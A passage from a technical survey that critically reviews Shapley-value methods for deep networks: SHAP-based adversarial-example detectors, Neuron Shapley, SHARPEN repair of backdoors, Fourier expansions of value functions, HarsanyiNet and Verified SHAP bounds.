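The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For the last row, Fidel and colleagues left out one combination of attack algorithm and distance measure at a time, trained the detector on the rest, and tested it on the missing combination.

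The detector thus did equally well on attacks it had not seen, but many of these were closely related to attacks in the training data. PGD, for instance, is a variation of the basic iterative method, which was also in the collection, so leaving out PGD still left a similar attack to train on.

The normal test images may also have been unusually easy. The ResNet-56 classified 9,339 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the test used exactly 9,339 normal images, so it probably excluded every image that the network got wrong without an attack. Such images may well have mixed signatures like those of adversarial examples, and a detector in use would have to handle them. It would also receive far more normal images than attacks. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial and the detector raises a false alarm on 5% of normal images, there will be about 50 false alarms for each real attack.

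It is also unclear what the Shapley values contribute. In this ResNet, each class's logit is a weighted sum of the 64 neurons' outputs, plus a constant, so a neuron's Shapley value for a logit is its weight times the difference between its output and the reference output. The 640 values would then be the 64 outputs, shifted and multiplied by ten different constants. If the payoff is a probability instead of a logit, the relationship is more complicated, but the signature still depends only on the 64 outputs, so it cannot contain information that they lack. Fidel and colleagues did not report the natural control, a detector trained on the outputs themselves. They cite an earlier detector that used internal activations and had an average accuracy of 0.87, but it protected different networks, and accuracy is not comparable with AUC.

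Fidel and colleagues also compared the signatures of individual images. Signatures of ordinary cars shared five distinctive rows. When an attack caused a car to be classified as a cat, two of these rows remained and part of the usual cat pattern appeared. They suggest that the surviving rows belong to robust features of cars, but call this speculation. Testing it would require changing the image and checking whether the neurons in those rows are harder to influence than the others.

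*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) later applied the same idea to attacks on computer networks. Its detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, trained only on the SHAP values of clean data. Fidel and colleagues had predicted that training without examples of attacks should be possible.

### When attackers know of the detector

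Fidel and colleagues left for future work any test against attackers who take the detector into account, so their scores show only how well it handled the attack tools of 2019. Vashagh and Razavi-Far note in *GraphRectify* (2026) that such attackers can often get past detectors that seemed reliable in ordinary tests. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), they trained a detector specifically to catch such attackers. It did better than several older kinds, but attackers who took it into account and made small changes to each pixel still evaded it about half the time or more.

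*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Suppose a system classifies an image correctly and, for every perturbation up to size $\epsilon$, either rejects the perturbed image or still gives the right label. That system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and withstands perturbations up to $\epsilon/2$. When the system rejects an image, the classifier searches for an accepted image within $\epsilon/2$ and copies its label. The search always succeeds because the unperturbed original lies within that distance. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon$ from the original, so the copied label must be right.

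The search would take far too long in practice, but the construction lets researchers compare claims about detectors with the best results for classifiers. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers more robust than any then known. One detector was claimed to handle at least 75% of CIFAR-10 images at a given perturbation size, while the best classifier handled only 30% at half that size. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of them.

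The one detector in Tramèr's list that relied on attributions was one of the two exceptions. Its claimed figure was at least 30% on ImageNet, below the best classifier's 55%, so the claim is plausible, but the detector offered little beyond what classifiers could already do. The same check is hard to apply to SHAP signatures because it requires a perturbation bound, and Fidel and colleagues do not state one for their results.

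Attackers can also use SHAP values. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, January 2026) uses them to guide attacks on image classifiers.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treated every filter in a network as a player and divided the network's performance among the filters. Their main example was Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters. To remove a filter, they fixed its output at its average over a set of validation images, which blocks information about the current image but keeps the typical signal to the next layer. The payoff $V(S)$ can be any measure, such as accuracy, of the network's performance with only the filters in $S$ working normally. They did not retrain the network for each coalition, because that would have required a prohibitive amount of computation.

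They estimated the values by permutation sampling, but removed filters from the full network instead of adding them to an empty one. One of two shortcuts to reduce computation was to stop each permutation once performance fell below a threshold and record 0 for the remaining filters. Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random already ruins its accuracy, so the values come almost entirely from coalitions that contain about nine tenths of the filters or more. Each value therefore resembles the average effect of deleting one filter from a network that is already missing a small random set of others.

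The other shortcut is adaptive sampling. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to identify the 100 most important filters, not to measure all 17,216 precisely. They kept a confidence interval for each filter's value and stopped sampling a filter once its interval lay clearly above or below the hundredth-largest estimate. They then used the computation on the filters that were still uncertain. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network, this multi-armed bandit method needed 8.7% of the samples that ordinary sampling required, and the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988.

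The calculation for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Accuracy depended heavily on a few filters. Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%, whereas removing 20 random filters made no difference.

To find filters responsible for adversarial vulnerability, Ghorbani and Zou changed the payoff to

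$$V(S)=\text{attack success rate}-\text{accuracy on clean images}$$

A filter gets a high value if it helps the attacker more than it helps ordinary classification. The attack was PGD with 30 steps and a bound of 16/255. It counted as a success only if the network predicted the target, a randomly chosen wrong class.

Removing the 16 filters with the highest values reduced the success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, the chance rate for one class among 1,000. Accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%. When Ghorbani and Zou instead chose filters by neuron conductance, a gradient-based measure of a unit's importance, they had to remove 20 for the same reduction, and clean accuracy fell to 53.2%.

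But Ghorbani and Zou had computed the perturbations for the intact network. They acknowledge that removing filters is not an effective defence against an attacker who designs new perturbations for the modified network. The modified network was also somewhat more resistant to attacks created using other architectures, whose success rates fell by 37% on average.

A perturbation designed to produce one particular class depends on the details of the network, so many kinds of damage might disrupt it. The comparison with conductance supports this, since removing the filters selected by conductance also worked, though it reduced clean accuracy more. A useful control would be to remove filters chosen without regard to the attack that lower clean accuracy by the same 7 points. Ghorbani and Zou also don't report which spatial frequencies the 16 filters respond to, so the experiment doesn't show whether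 the attack worked through high frequencies.

They found a rank correlation of only 0.3 between these values and the values for accuracy, and concluded that filters interact differently on attacked and clean images. The payoff suggests another reading. By linearity, a filter's value in this game is its value for attack success minus its value for accuracy. If the filters' contributions to attack success were unrelated to their contributions to accuracy, the subtraction would make the correlation negative. A correlation of 0.3 therefore suggests that filters that help the attacker also tend to help ordinary classification, which would explain why removing them reduces accuracy.

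Anyone repeating the experiment also needs to know how the stopping rule works with this payoff, but the paper describes no rule other than the 20% threshold for Inception-v3. The payoff is only about 0.26 for the full network and about −0.67 after the 16 filters are removed, so applying that threshold directly would end most orders almost immediately.

### Locating and adjusting faulty neurons

Sun and colleagues adjust the weights of units instead of deleting the units. Their method from April 2026, SHARPEN, addresses backdoors, unfairness and vulnerability to adversarial examples. A network has a backdoor if someone has tampered with its training data so that a hidden trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, makes the network predict a class the attacker chose. Sun and colleagues measured unfairness by how much predictions differed between groups, such as men and women.

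SHARPEN runs a clean network and a faulty one on the same problematic input and computes Deep SHAP values for their internal units. A unit's score is the absolute difference between its values in the two networks:

$$C(j)=\bigl|\phi_j^{\text{faulty}}-\phi_j^{\text{clean}}\bigr|$$

The method selects the layers with the highest average scores, then the highest-scoring units within them. In a test on one backdoor, repair worked best with 20 units.

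The repair step searches for better weights with CMA-ES, an algorithm that doesn't use gradients. It draws a set of random weight changes, tests the network with each, and shifts the next draw towards the changes that worked best. It also learns which weights should change together. The goal is to reduce the fault while keeping clean accuracy high, the units' activations close to normal and the weight changes small.

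The need for a clean network limits the method. For a backdoor, the clean network is the one from before the attack, and anyone who still has it could use it instead. For adversarial vulnerability, there is no obvious clean version, since standard training produces the vulnerability. Sun and colleagues describe which inputs to use for this task but not what to use in place of the clean network.

They compared SHARPEN with several repair methods. CARE identifies faulty neurons by causal analysis and searches for new weights, APRNN computes a repair by linear programming, and IR adjusts influential neurons by gradient descent. AI-Lancet reverses the signs of suspicious neurons, and INNER uses probes to find neurons and then optimises them. They also included specialised methods, such as the backdoor defence SAU, the adversarial training method PIAT, and IDNN, which freezes neurons that cause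 unfairness.

Their score for a repair is the percentage reduction in the fault plus the percentage change in accuracy. The first three rows of the table show averages over three backdoors for each network, and the last row shows averages over five tests.

| Fault and network | Change in fault (%) | Change in accuracy (%) | Score | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 | −98.7 | −1.0 | 97.8 | APRNN, 93.2 |
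| Backdoors, ResNet-18 on traffic signs | −100.0 | +4.7 | 104.6 | INNER, 94.0 |
| Backdoors, VGG-16 on ten ImageNet classes | −91.9 | −5.3 | 86.6 | APRNN, 83.1 |
| Adversarial examples, VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 | −95.0 | −0.7 | 94.3 | CARE, 88.1 |
| Adversarial examples, ResNet-18 on traffic signs | −99.8 | −0.4 | 99.4 | CARE, 94.2 |
| Unfairness, two small networks on tabular data | −78.1 | −1.8 | 76.2 | IDNN, 64.4 |

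SHARPEN had the best average score in every row, but not in every individual test. On VGG-16, SAU did better against two of the three backdoors. SHARPEN also lost the most accuracy on this network, dropping 11.3% from a starting accuracy of 90.67% when repairing the backdoor triggered by a pixel patch. INNER is listed as raising accuracy by 19.86% on a network that started at 86.89%, which must be an error because the result would be above 100%. Correcting it could only lower INNER's score, so SHARPEN would still come first.

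The adversarial results are weak evidence of robustness to new attacks. Sun and colleagues used only FGSM, which is much weaker than PGD. They also generated the adversarial examples before the repair, then used some to repair the network and the rest to test it. On CIFAR-10, the success rate started at 80%, so a 95% reduction leaves about 4%, but this is the success rate of old perturbations on a changed network, as in the Neuron Shapley experiment. The test is also unfair to PIAT, because adversarial training aims to protect a network against attacks computed on that network. A fairer comparison would use AutoAttack to generate new attacks on each repaired network.

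The best evidence that the choice of neurons matters is a control experiment in which Sun and colleagues repeated the repair with randomly chosen neurons and with the lowest-scoring ones. On adversarial examples for VGG-13, the success rate fell by 0.48% with random neurons and 0.66% with the lowest-scoring ones, compared with 95% for the highest-scoring ones. The contrast was just as large for one backdoor but smaller for racial unfairness, where the reductions were 36% with random neurons and 91% with the highest-scoring ones.

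These results don't show that Shapley values are better than simpler ways of choosing neurons. In one of the backdoor tests, the highest-scoring layers were the last two fully connected ones, where a change affects the class scores most directly. The paper doesn't specify whether the random neurons came from the same layers as the selected ones, so part of the difference could come from the choice of layer. A stricter test would compare Shapley values with a ranking of neurons in the same layers by the difference in their raw activations.

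## Fourier analysis of the model instead of the image

So far, frequency has mostly meant how fast a wave varies across an image. Several recent papers on Shapley values instead apply a Fourier transform to the value function, where a term's frequency is the number of players it depends on jointly. A low-frequency term involves only one or two players, whether these are pixels, words or medical measurements.

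### Waves over coalitions

One can write any value function on $n$ players as

$$v(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}c(S)\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$$

Here $T$ is the coalition that is present, and the sum has one term for each set $S$ of players. A term changes sign whenever a member of $S$ joins or leaves $T$, and other players have no effect on it. The term for a single player changes only when that player moves, while the term for all $n$ players changes at every move, so it has the highest frequency. The coefficients are signed averages of the payoffs:

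$$c(S)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{T\subseteq N}v(T)\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$$

The Shapley value follows from the four axioms. Take the single term $(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$ as a game. Players outside $S$ never change it, so the null player axiom gives them zero. Players inside $S$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares. By efficiency, these shares add up to the term's value for the full coalition minus its value for the empty one, which is $(-1)^{|S|}-1$. This total is −2 if $S$ has an odd number of members and 0 if it has an even number. Each member of an odd set therefore gets $-2/|S|$, and each member of an even set gets nothing. Linearity then gives

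$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{\substack{S\ni i\\ |S|\ \text{odd}}}\frac{c(S)}{|S|}$$

The minus sign appears because a single player's term falls from 1 to −1 when that player joins. A player who raises the payoff on average therefore has a negative coefficient. *ProxySPEX* (2025) gives both this formula and the one for the Banzhaf value, $-2c(\{i\})$, which uses only the single-player terms.

When a set has an odd number of members, its coefficient affects each member's Shapley value less as the set gets larger. For example, a coefficient of 0.1 changes each member's Shapley value by 0.067 in a set of three and by 0.013 in a set of fifteen. Sets with an even number of members contribute nothing to Shapley values, however large their coefficients.

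In the earlier game with three frequency bands, the coefficients for odd sets are −0.2875 for L, −0.1125 for M, −0.0375 for H and −0.0125 for all three together. H's Shapley value is $-2(-0.0375-0.0125/3)\approx0.083$, as before. The coefficient for the pair L and H, 0.0375, is as large in magnitude as H's own but affects no player's share.

Players still get credit for what they achieve in pairs. The Fourier expansion splits the extra 0.1 that L and H add as a pair into four terms of size 0.025: a constant, one for L, one for H and one for the pair. H receives its half of the 0.1 through its single-player term.

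### A game in which both players get zero

Consider a game with $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(1)=v(2)=1$ and $v(12)=0$. It pays 1 if exactly one player is present, a rule that logicians call exclusive or. Its expansion has only a constant and a term for the pair:

$$v(T)=\tfrac12-\tfrac12(-1)^{|T|}$$

Both Shapley values are therefore zero. Averaging over the orders of arrival gives the same result, since each player adds 1 when arriving first and removes 1 when arriving second. Yet adding or removing either player always changes the payoff. Checking that the shares add up to the total doesn't reveal this, because the full and empty coalitions have the same payoff and the shares correctly sum to zero.

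*ProxySPEX* also lists a score called influence, which adds up the squared coefficients of every set that contains a player. Each player's influence here is 1/4. Squares cannot cancel, so influence detects this kind of dependence, but it doesn't show whether a player raises or lowers the payoff.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses complements to describe what the Shapley value discards. A coalition's complement is the set of players absent from it. Terms of even size have the same value for a coalition and its complement, while terms of odd size have opposite values. Shapley values therefore depend only on the differences $v(T)-v(N\setminus T)$. In the exclusive-or game, all these differences are zero.

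This also explains why antithetic sampling works well. An order and its reverse pass through complementary coalitions, so the even terms cancel exactly instead of adding noise to the estimate. Fumagalli and colleagues prove a similar result for regression methods such as Kernel SHAP. If each sampled coalition is paired with its complement, the regression splits into separate fits for the odd and even parts, and only the odd part affects the Shapley values.

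### From present and absent to many values

The expansion above describes coalitions, in which a player is either present or absent. *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations* (Morales, 2025) expands the model itself and lets each input take any finite number of values. Each input gets a constant function and others that average to zero over its values, so smoking status with four categories needs a constant and three other functions. Multiplying one function from each input gives a basis function $\Psi_k$, and the coefficient $\hat h(k)$ is its weight in the model $h$.

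Morales assumes that the inputs are independent and defines absence by averaging over the missing inputs. If $d(k)$ is the number of inputs on which $\Psi_k$ depends, the SHAP value of input $i$ at the point $x^*$ is

$$\phi_i(x^*)=\sum_{k:\,k_i\neq0}\frac{\hat h(k)\,\Psi_k(x^*)}{d(k)}$$

Terms of even size count in this formula. Each non-constant function averages to zero, so a term vanishes unless all its inputs are present, and those inputs then share it equally. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and we want to explain its output of 0 for the input (1, 1). With a fixed baseline of (0, 0), this is the exclusive-or game and both inputs get zero. If we instead average over all four possible inputs with equal weight, each gets −1/4. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether the attributions show that the output depends on the inputs.

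### The stability results

Morales also limits how much SHAP values can change when one keeps only a set $K$ of the terms, which gives a simplified model $h_K$:

$$|\phi_i(h)-\phi_i(h_K)|\le\Bigl(\sum_{k\notin K,\ k_i\neq0}\frac{\Psi_k(x^*)^2}{d(k)^2}\Bigr)^{1/2}\|h-h_K\|$$

The last factor is the root-mean-square difference between the two models. The factor before it can be very large, because it adds up contributions from all the dropped terms that involve input $i$. With 20 binary inputs whose values are equally likely, this factor is about 74 if we keep all terms of up to three inputs. With 256 such inputs, the number of players that Chen, Ren and Yan used on CIFAR-10, it exceeds $10^{36}$. The actual error is usually far smaller, since the limit covers the case where the errors from all the dropped terms have the same sign. But the limit is too loose to be a useful guarantee with that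 many inputs.

The corresponding result for neural networks uses the fact that a network with random weights approaches a Gaussian process, a well-understood kind of random function, as its layers get wider. The bound on the average error has the same large factor, multiplied by the expected size of the dropped terms in the infinite network plus a distance $\epsilon_N$ between the finite and infinite networks. Morales describes the finite network as trained, but the infinite-width limit he uses applies to networks at random initialisation. He doesn't estimate $\epsilon_N$ for any real network.

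The strongest claim, made in an appendix, is that a feature's SHAP value is "mainly determined by the low-frequency content of the predictor". The inputs there are continuous, and frequency means how rapidly the network's output oscillates as they vary, as in Luo's thesis. Morales removes all frequencies above a cutoff $r$ and argues that the SHAP values change by at most $Cr^{-k}$, where $k$ measures the smoothness of the network. Even if this is correct, it only shows that the SHAP values change little when the cutoff is high enough. Without a value for the constant $C$, one can't tell whether the necessary cutoff is low.

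The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that two functions with a small mean-square difference have similar SHAP values. The SHAP values add up to the payoff of the full coalition, which is the network's output at the single point $x^*$, minus the average output. Changing the function by 1 in a tiny region around $x^*$ therefore changes their sum by about 1, even though the mean-square difference between the old and new functions is almost zero.

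Requiring a smoothness $k$ greater than $n/2$ would repair the argument for $n$ inputs, with the slower rate $r^{n/2-k}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the network would need more than 1,536 derivatives. Networks built from units of the form $\max(0,\cdot)$ have kinks, where even the first derivative doesn't exist. The theorem also requires the output to be square-integrable over the whole input space. Ordinary networks rarely satisfy this because their outputs need not shrink to zero far from the data.

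### The stroke experiment

Morales tested the method on medical records of 4,795 patients, 229 of whom had had a stroke. He divided age, blood glucose and body mass index into eight ranges each and trained a network with three hidden layers. He then approximated its output with terms that each involve at most three inputs, and compared the resulting SHAP values with those from Kernel SHAP in eight age groups.

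The two methods mostly ranked the inputs alike. The largest disagreement was in the youngest group, where work type ranked eighth of nine with the Fourier method (average absolute value 0.018) and second with Kernel SHAP (0.068). The comparison uses averages over patients, so it could hide larger differences between individual explanations. It also doesn't include exact Shapley values as a reference, although about ten inputs form only about a thousand coalitions.

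The paper's account of the results doesn't match its tables. According to the text, whether a patient had ever married was no longer the dominant factor from age 37, when smoking and other medical factors became more important. In the tables, marriage ranks first in all eight age groups with both methods. Morales attributes its importance among younger patients partly to its correlation with age. That correlation also violates the assumption of independent inputs, and he names dependent inputs as an open problem.

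Kernel SHAP took 475 to 623 seconds per age group, and the Fourier method took 1.4 to 3.2 milliseconds. The Fourier method was therefore 180,000 to 450,000 times faster, which is between five and six orders of magnitude, not the "roughly eight" stated in the text. These times exclude building the expansion.

### Computing SHAP values from a few terms

Morales builds on FourierSHAP, which *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) introduced for models with binary inputs. FourierSHAP queries the model to find a small number of Fourier terms that approximate it well, then computes SHAP values from those terms without going through the coalitions.

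The calculation compares the example being explained with each background example in turn. Features with the same value in both are null players. A term contributes only if it involves an odd number of the features that differ, and those features share its contribution equally. FourierSHAP averages the results over the background examples. With $n$ features, $b$ background examples and $k$ terms, the work grows in proportion to $nbk$ rather than $2^n$.

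Gorji and colleagues tested FourierSHAP on a network with 40 inputs that predicts how fast a graphics card multiplies matrices. For 100 predictions and 100 background examples, Kernel SHAP took 35 seconds and FourierSHAP 14 milliseconds. With 400 of each, the times were 265 seconds and 213 milliseconds. These figures exclude the search for the Fourier terms, which usually takes the most computation. The search runs only once per model, so FourierSHAP's advantage depends on how many predictions one wants to explain.

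FourierSHAP was tested on two small neural networks and two tree ensembles, none of them for images. In three of these four settings, it was more accurate than FastSHAP, a network trained to output SHAP values directly, at similar speeds. Accuracy was measured against Kernel SHAP values that had converged after heavy sampling. To use FourierSHAP on continuous inputs such as pixel values, one would first have to divide them into categories.

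*SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (Tsui, Musharaf et al., 2025) applies the same idea to models of DNA, RNA and proteins. Tsui et al. report that, once the initial analysis of the model is complete, their explanations are orders of magnitude faster than those of existing methods. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses the idea to look for interactions among about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier interaction methods handled about 20. Kang et al. prefer Fourier terms to terms that count only when every member is present, because small errors in the payoffs cause only small errors in the Fourier coefficients.

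Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, OddSHAP, estimates the values for one prediction at a time. It samples each coalition together with its complement, fits decision trees to find the most important odd terms, and runs a regression on those terms and the single-player ones. Its estimates approach the exact values as it samples more coalitions. The table gives mean squared errors multiplied by 100,000. Most methods used about 100 coalitions per player. ViT is a vision transformer with 16 image patches as players, DistilBERT is a language model with 14 text tokens, and the Cancer and NHANES tests use tree models with 30 and 79 inputs.

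| Method | ViT | DistilBERT | Cancer | NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 12 | 62 | 11 | 350 |
| LeverageSHAP, an improved Kernel SHAP | 3.5 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 62 |
| RegressionMSR, decision trees with a correction | 1.0 | 3.1 | 30 | 24 |
| FFD-RD, which ignores interactions of five or more players | 53 | 160 | 0.064 | – |
| FourierSHAP | 490 | 1,900 | 7,700 | 17,000 |
| OddSHAP | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.42 | 5.8 |

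OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight tests, but RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on both deep networks. FourierSHAP had the worst average rank, behind even plain permutation sampling. This comparison shows that a sparse expansion can be inaccurate when few evaluations are available, but it doesn't test FourierSHAP's main advantage, which is reusing one expansion for many predictions.

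The results for FFD-RD also suggest that low-order terms are not always enough. FFD-RD was very accurate on the Cancer trees but worse than permutation sampling on both deep networks. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this to interactions of five or more players, and their estimates of the size of these interactions support the explanation. Gorji and colleagues' theoretical argument for low-order terms is about fully connected networks with binary inputs, so it may not hold for transformers.

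### Why this does not measure fine detail

The order of a term, like the order of an interaction, is a count of players and doesn't depend on what they contain. Suppose the players are the three image bands and a network scores 1 whenever H is present and 0 otherwise. Its expansion is

$$v(T)=\tfrac12-\tfrac12(-1)^{|\{H\}\cap T|}$$

Apart from the constant, this has only a single-player term, which is the lowest possible order, even though the network relies entirely on fine detail. A network that needs two coarse bands together has a pair term, and so a higher order, even though it uses no fine detail.

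The continuous frequencies in Morales's appendix don't measure fine detail either, for the same reason as those in Luo's thesis. For example, a network that outputs $\sin(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is a very faint checkerboard that alternates at every pixel, has a low frequency but responds only to the finest wave an image can contain.

Measuring reliance on fine detail requires players that separate fine structure from coarse, as in the studies of image frequencies. The expansion over coalitions could then add to the results of those studies. I-ASIDE already evaluates all 256 coalitions of its eight frequency bands, which is enough to calculate every coefficient without running the network again. The pair terms would show whether the effect of a high band depends on whether a low one is present.

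## How exact and how stable are Shapley values for deep networks?

Most of the Shapley values in the experiments so far are estimates, either from sampled coalitions or from Deep SHAP's backward pass, so they can differ from the exact values that the Shapley formula gives for the same network, players and baseline. Even the exact values can be unstable, differing greatly between two nearly identical images. More computation reduces sampling error but cannot remove this instability. Stability does not guarantee accuracy either, since a method that gave every pixel an equal share of the output would be very stable but almost always wrong.

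### A network designed for exact values

Exact values usually require every coalition, because nobody can tell from an ordinary network's parameters which groups of inputs matter jointly. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, avoid the problem with a new architecture in which each hidden unit represents one known group. The Shapley value splits the Harsanyi interaction $I(S)$, the extra amount that only the complete group $S$ adds, evenly among its members:

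$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

Each unit takes inputs from a set of units in the previous layer, called its children, which are selected during training. The unit outputs zero if any child outputs zero. Otherwise, it computes a weighted sum of the children's outputs and replaces a negative sum with zero, as ordinary units do. Absent inputs have the value zero, so removing any input that a unit depends on, directly or through its children, switches the unit off. Other inputs have no effect on it.

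The network's output is a weighted sum of all the units. If unit $u$ has output $z_u$ and weight $w_u$ and depends on the group $R_u$, then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{u:\,i\in R_u}\frac{w_u z_u}{|R_u|}$$

Suppose one unit depends on patches A and B and adds 0.6 to the output, while another depends on A, B and C and subtracts 0.3. A and B each get $0.3-0.1=0.2$, and C gets −0.1. These values sum to 0.3, the total effect of the two units. A single run of the network gives every $z_u$, and the remaining arithmetic is fast.

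A gate that jumps between on and off is hard to train, so Chen and colleagues use one that opens gradually as the children become more active. It still closes completely if any child is at zero, so the Shapley values remain exact.

The table compares the classification accuracy, in percent, of HarsanyiNet and two versions of an earlier design, ShapNet. The shallow version also gives exact Shapley values but combines only a few inputs at a time. The deep version combines more inputs, but its values are not exact. The last column gives their root-mean-square error.

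| Dataset | HarsanyiNet | Shallow ShapNet | Deep ShapNet | Error of Deep ShapNet's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.16 | 40.18 | 93.85 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.34 | 20.48 | 73.51 | 0.409 |
| Census | 84.57 | 84.14 | 84.72 | 0.412 |
| Yeast | 59.91 | 57.17 | 59.70 | 0.127 |
| TV news | 82.20 | 79.72 | 82.46 | 0.239 |

The errors of HarsanyiNet and Shallow ShapNet were below one millionth, which is ordinary rounding error. For images, Chen and colleagues checked this on 12 players at a time, since these have only 4,096 coalitions. They also compared HarsanyiNet's values for whole images with sampled estimates. On MNIST, the difference was 0.017 after 5,000 samples and 0.012 after 10,000. Sampling error should shrink by about this much when the number of samples doubles, so most of the difference probably came from sampling.

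### What the design costs

HarsanyiNet is generally somewhat less accurate than standard networks. It scored 89.34% on CIFAR-10, about four points below the ResNet-56 that Fidel and colleagues used to test their attack detector. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, it scored 95.48%, compared with 97.9% for a ResNet-50. On chest X-rays, however, it slightly outperformed a specialised network, with 96.75% against 96.3%. Each training pass through the data took about twice as long as for ordinary networks of similar size.

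The players are locations in a grid of features, not pixels. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary convolutional layer turns the image into a 16 by 16 grid. For the flowers and X-rays, the grid comes from a pretrained VGG-16, so much of the image processing happens before the Shapley calculation. Each location in such a grid responds to a large area of the picture, and neighbouring areas overlap. The Shapley values are therefore exact for the grid but only roughly indicate which parts of the picture mattered.

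The design is of little use for the earlier questions about robustness. HarsanyiNet gives exact values only for itself, so it can't explain an existing ResNet, with or without adversarial training. It also fixes the baseline at zero. Its units represent groups of locations, whereas every wave in a Fourier transform covers the whole image, so getting frequency values would require training a new network that takes Fourier coefficients as inputs.

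### Bounds for an existing network

*Verified SHAP*, by Boetius and colleagues, works on existing networks. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each Shapley value and tightens them until they meet or time runs out. The true value always lies between the bounds, whereas a sampling method can only make large errors unlikely.

The method handles coalitions in groups called branches. In each branch, some players are always present, some are always absent, and the rest are free. The method starts with one branch containing all the coalitions. It allows each free player to be present, absent or any mixture of the two, so that the inputs form a continuous range. It then calculates bounds on the output of each layer in turn over this range. This technique, called bound propagation, comes from research on proving that networks withstand attacks. It gives lower and upper bounds, $\underline{\Delta}_B$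 and $\overline{\Delta}_B$, on player $i$'s marginal contribution in the branch.

The limits on the Shapley value are weighted sums over the branches:

$$\sum_B\Lambda_B\,\underline{\Delta}_B\ \le\ \phi_i\ \le\ \sum_B\Lambda_B\,\overline{\Delta}_B,\qquad \Lambda_B=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

Here $s$ is the number of players other than $i$ whose presence or absence the branch fixes, and $r$ is the number of those fixed as present. The weight $\Lambda_B$ is the total Shapley weight of all the coalitions in the branch, so there is no need to list them individually.

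Next, the method picks the branches that contribute most to the gap and splits each in two, with one more player present in one half and absent in the other. It chooses the player whose presence could change the result fastest, according to bounds on the gradient. A branch needs no further splitting once its upper and lower bounds are equal. In the worst case, splitting continues until each branch holds a single coalition, so the method checks every coalition. But splitting also stops on any branch where the network is linear, and networks built from $\max(0,\cdot)$ units are piecewise linear.

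The single hidden unit that exposed Deep SHAP's error illustrates this. Its output is $\max(0,\,-1+a+b)$, with an input of $a=1$, $b=3$ and a baseline of zero. The player $a$ adds $\max(0,b)-\max(0,b-1)$, where $b$ can be anything from 0 to 3. Bounding the two terms separately gives 0 to 3 and 0 to 2, so the difference lies between −2 and 3. A method that tracks how both terms depend on the same $b$ narrows this to between 0 and 1. Splitting on whether $b$ is present then gives the exact value. The player $a$ adds 0 when $b$ is absent and 1 when it is present, and each branch has a weight of 1/2, so the Shapley value of $a$ is exactly 0.5.

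Boetius and colleagues bound the value of each coalition instead of one player's marginal contribution, which lets them reuse the same branches for all players.

### How large a problem the method can handle

The table gives median run times in seconds for ten test examples per dataset on one graphics card. The value function averages over 100 background examples. "Within 10%" means the true value differs from the midpoint of the two limits by at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of memory or exceeded 600 seconds.

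| Dataset | Features | Units per hidden layer | Checking every coalition | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German | 20 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto | 25 | 32, 32 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel | 27 | 8, 8 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
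| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | – | 269 | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | – | 13 | – | – |

Verified SHAP computed exact Shapley values for up to 25 features, which form about 34 million coalitions. Checking every coalition was faster with up to 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that.

Limits of plus or minus 10% may not show whether a typical feature helps or harms, because with 60 features the average share of the output is only about 1.7% if the baseline output is near zero. For one Sonar example, the margin had fallen to 1.13% after 400 seconds, which is still two thirds of that average share. The margin depends heavily on the bounding technique. The simplest technique, which treats every term separately, left a margin of 28.77% for the same example after the same time. In tests on three small datasets, allowing mixtures of present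 and absent widened the limits very little, and nearly all of the excess width came from bound propagation.

The number of features and the size of the network do not predict the run time well. On the Mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues widened a single hidden layer from 1 unit to 32,768, and the run time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. However, these data are easy to classify, and most of the networks probably learned much the same rule. For a lung cancer network with 56 features and only eight hidden units, the method never reached tight limits. It also failed on networks for hepatitis C and online news. The width of the first limits predicted well how many branches the method would need, so a user can anticipate such failures.

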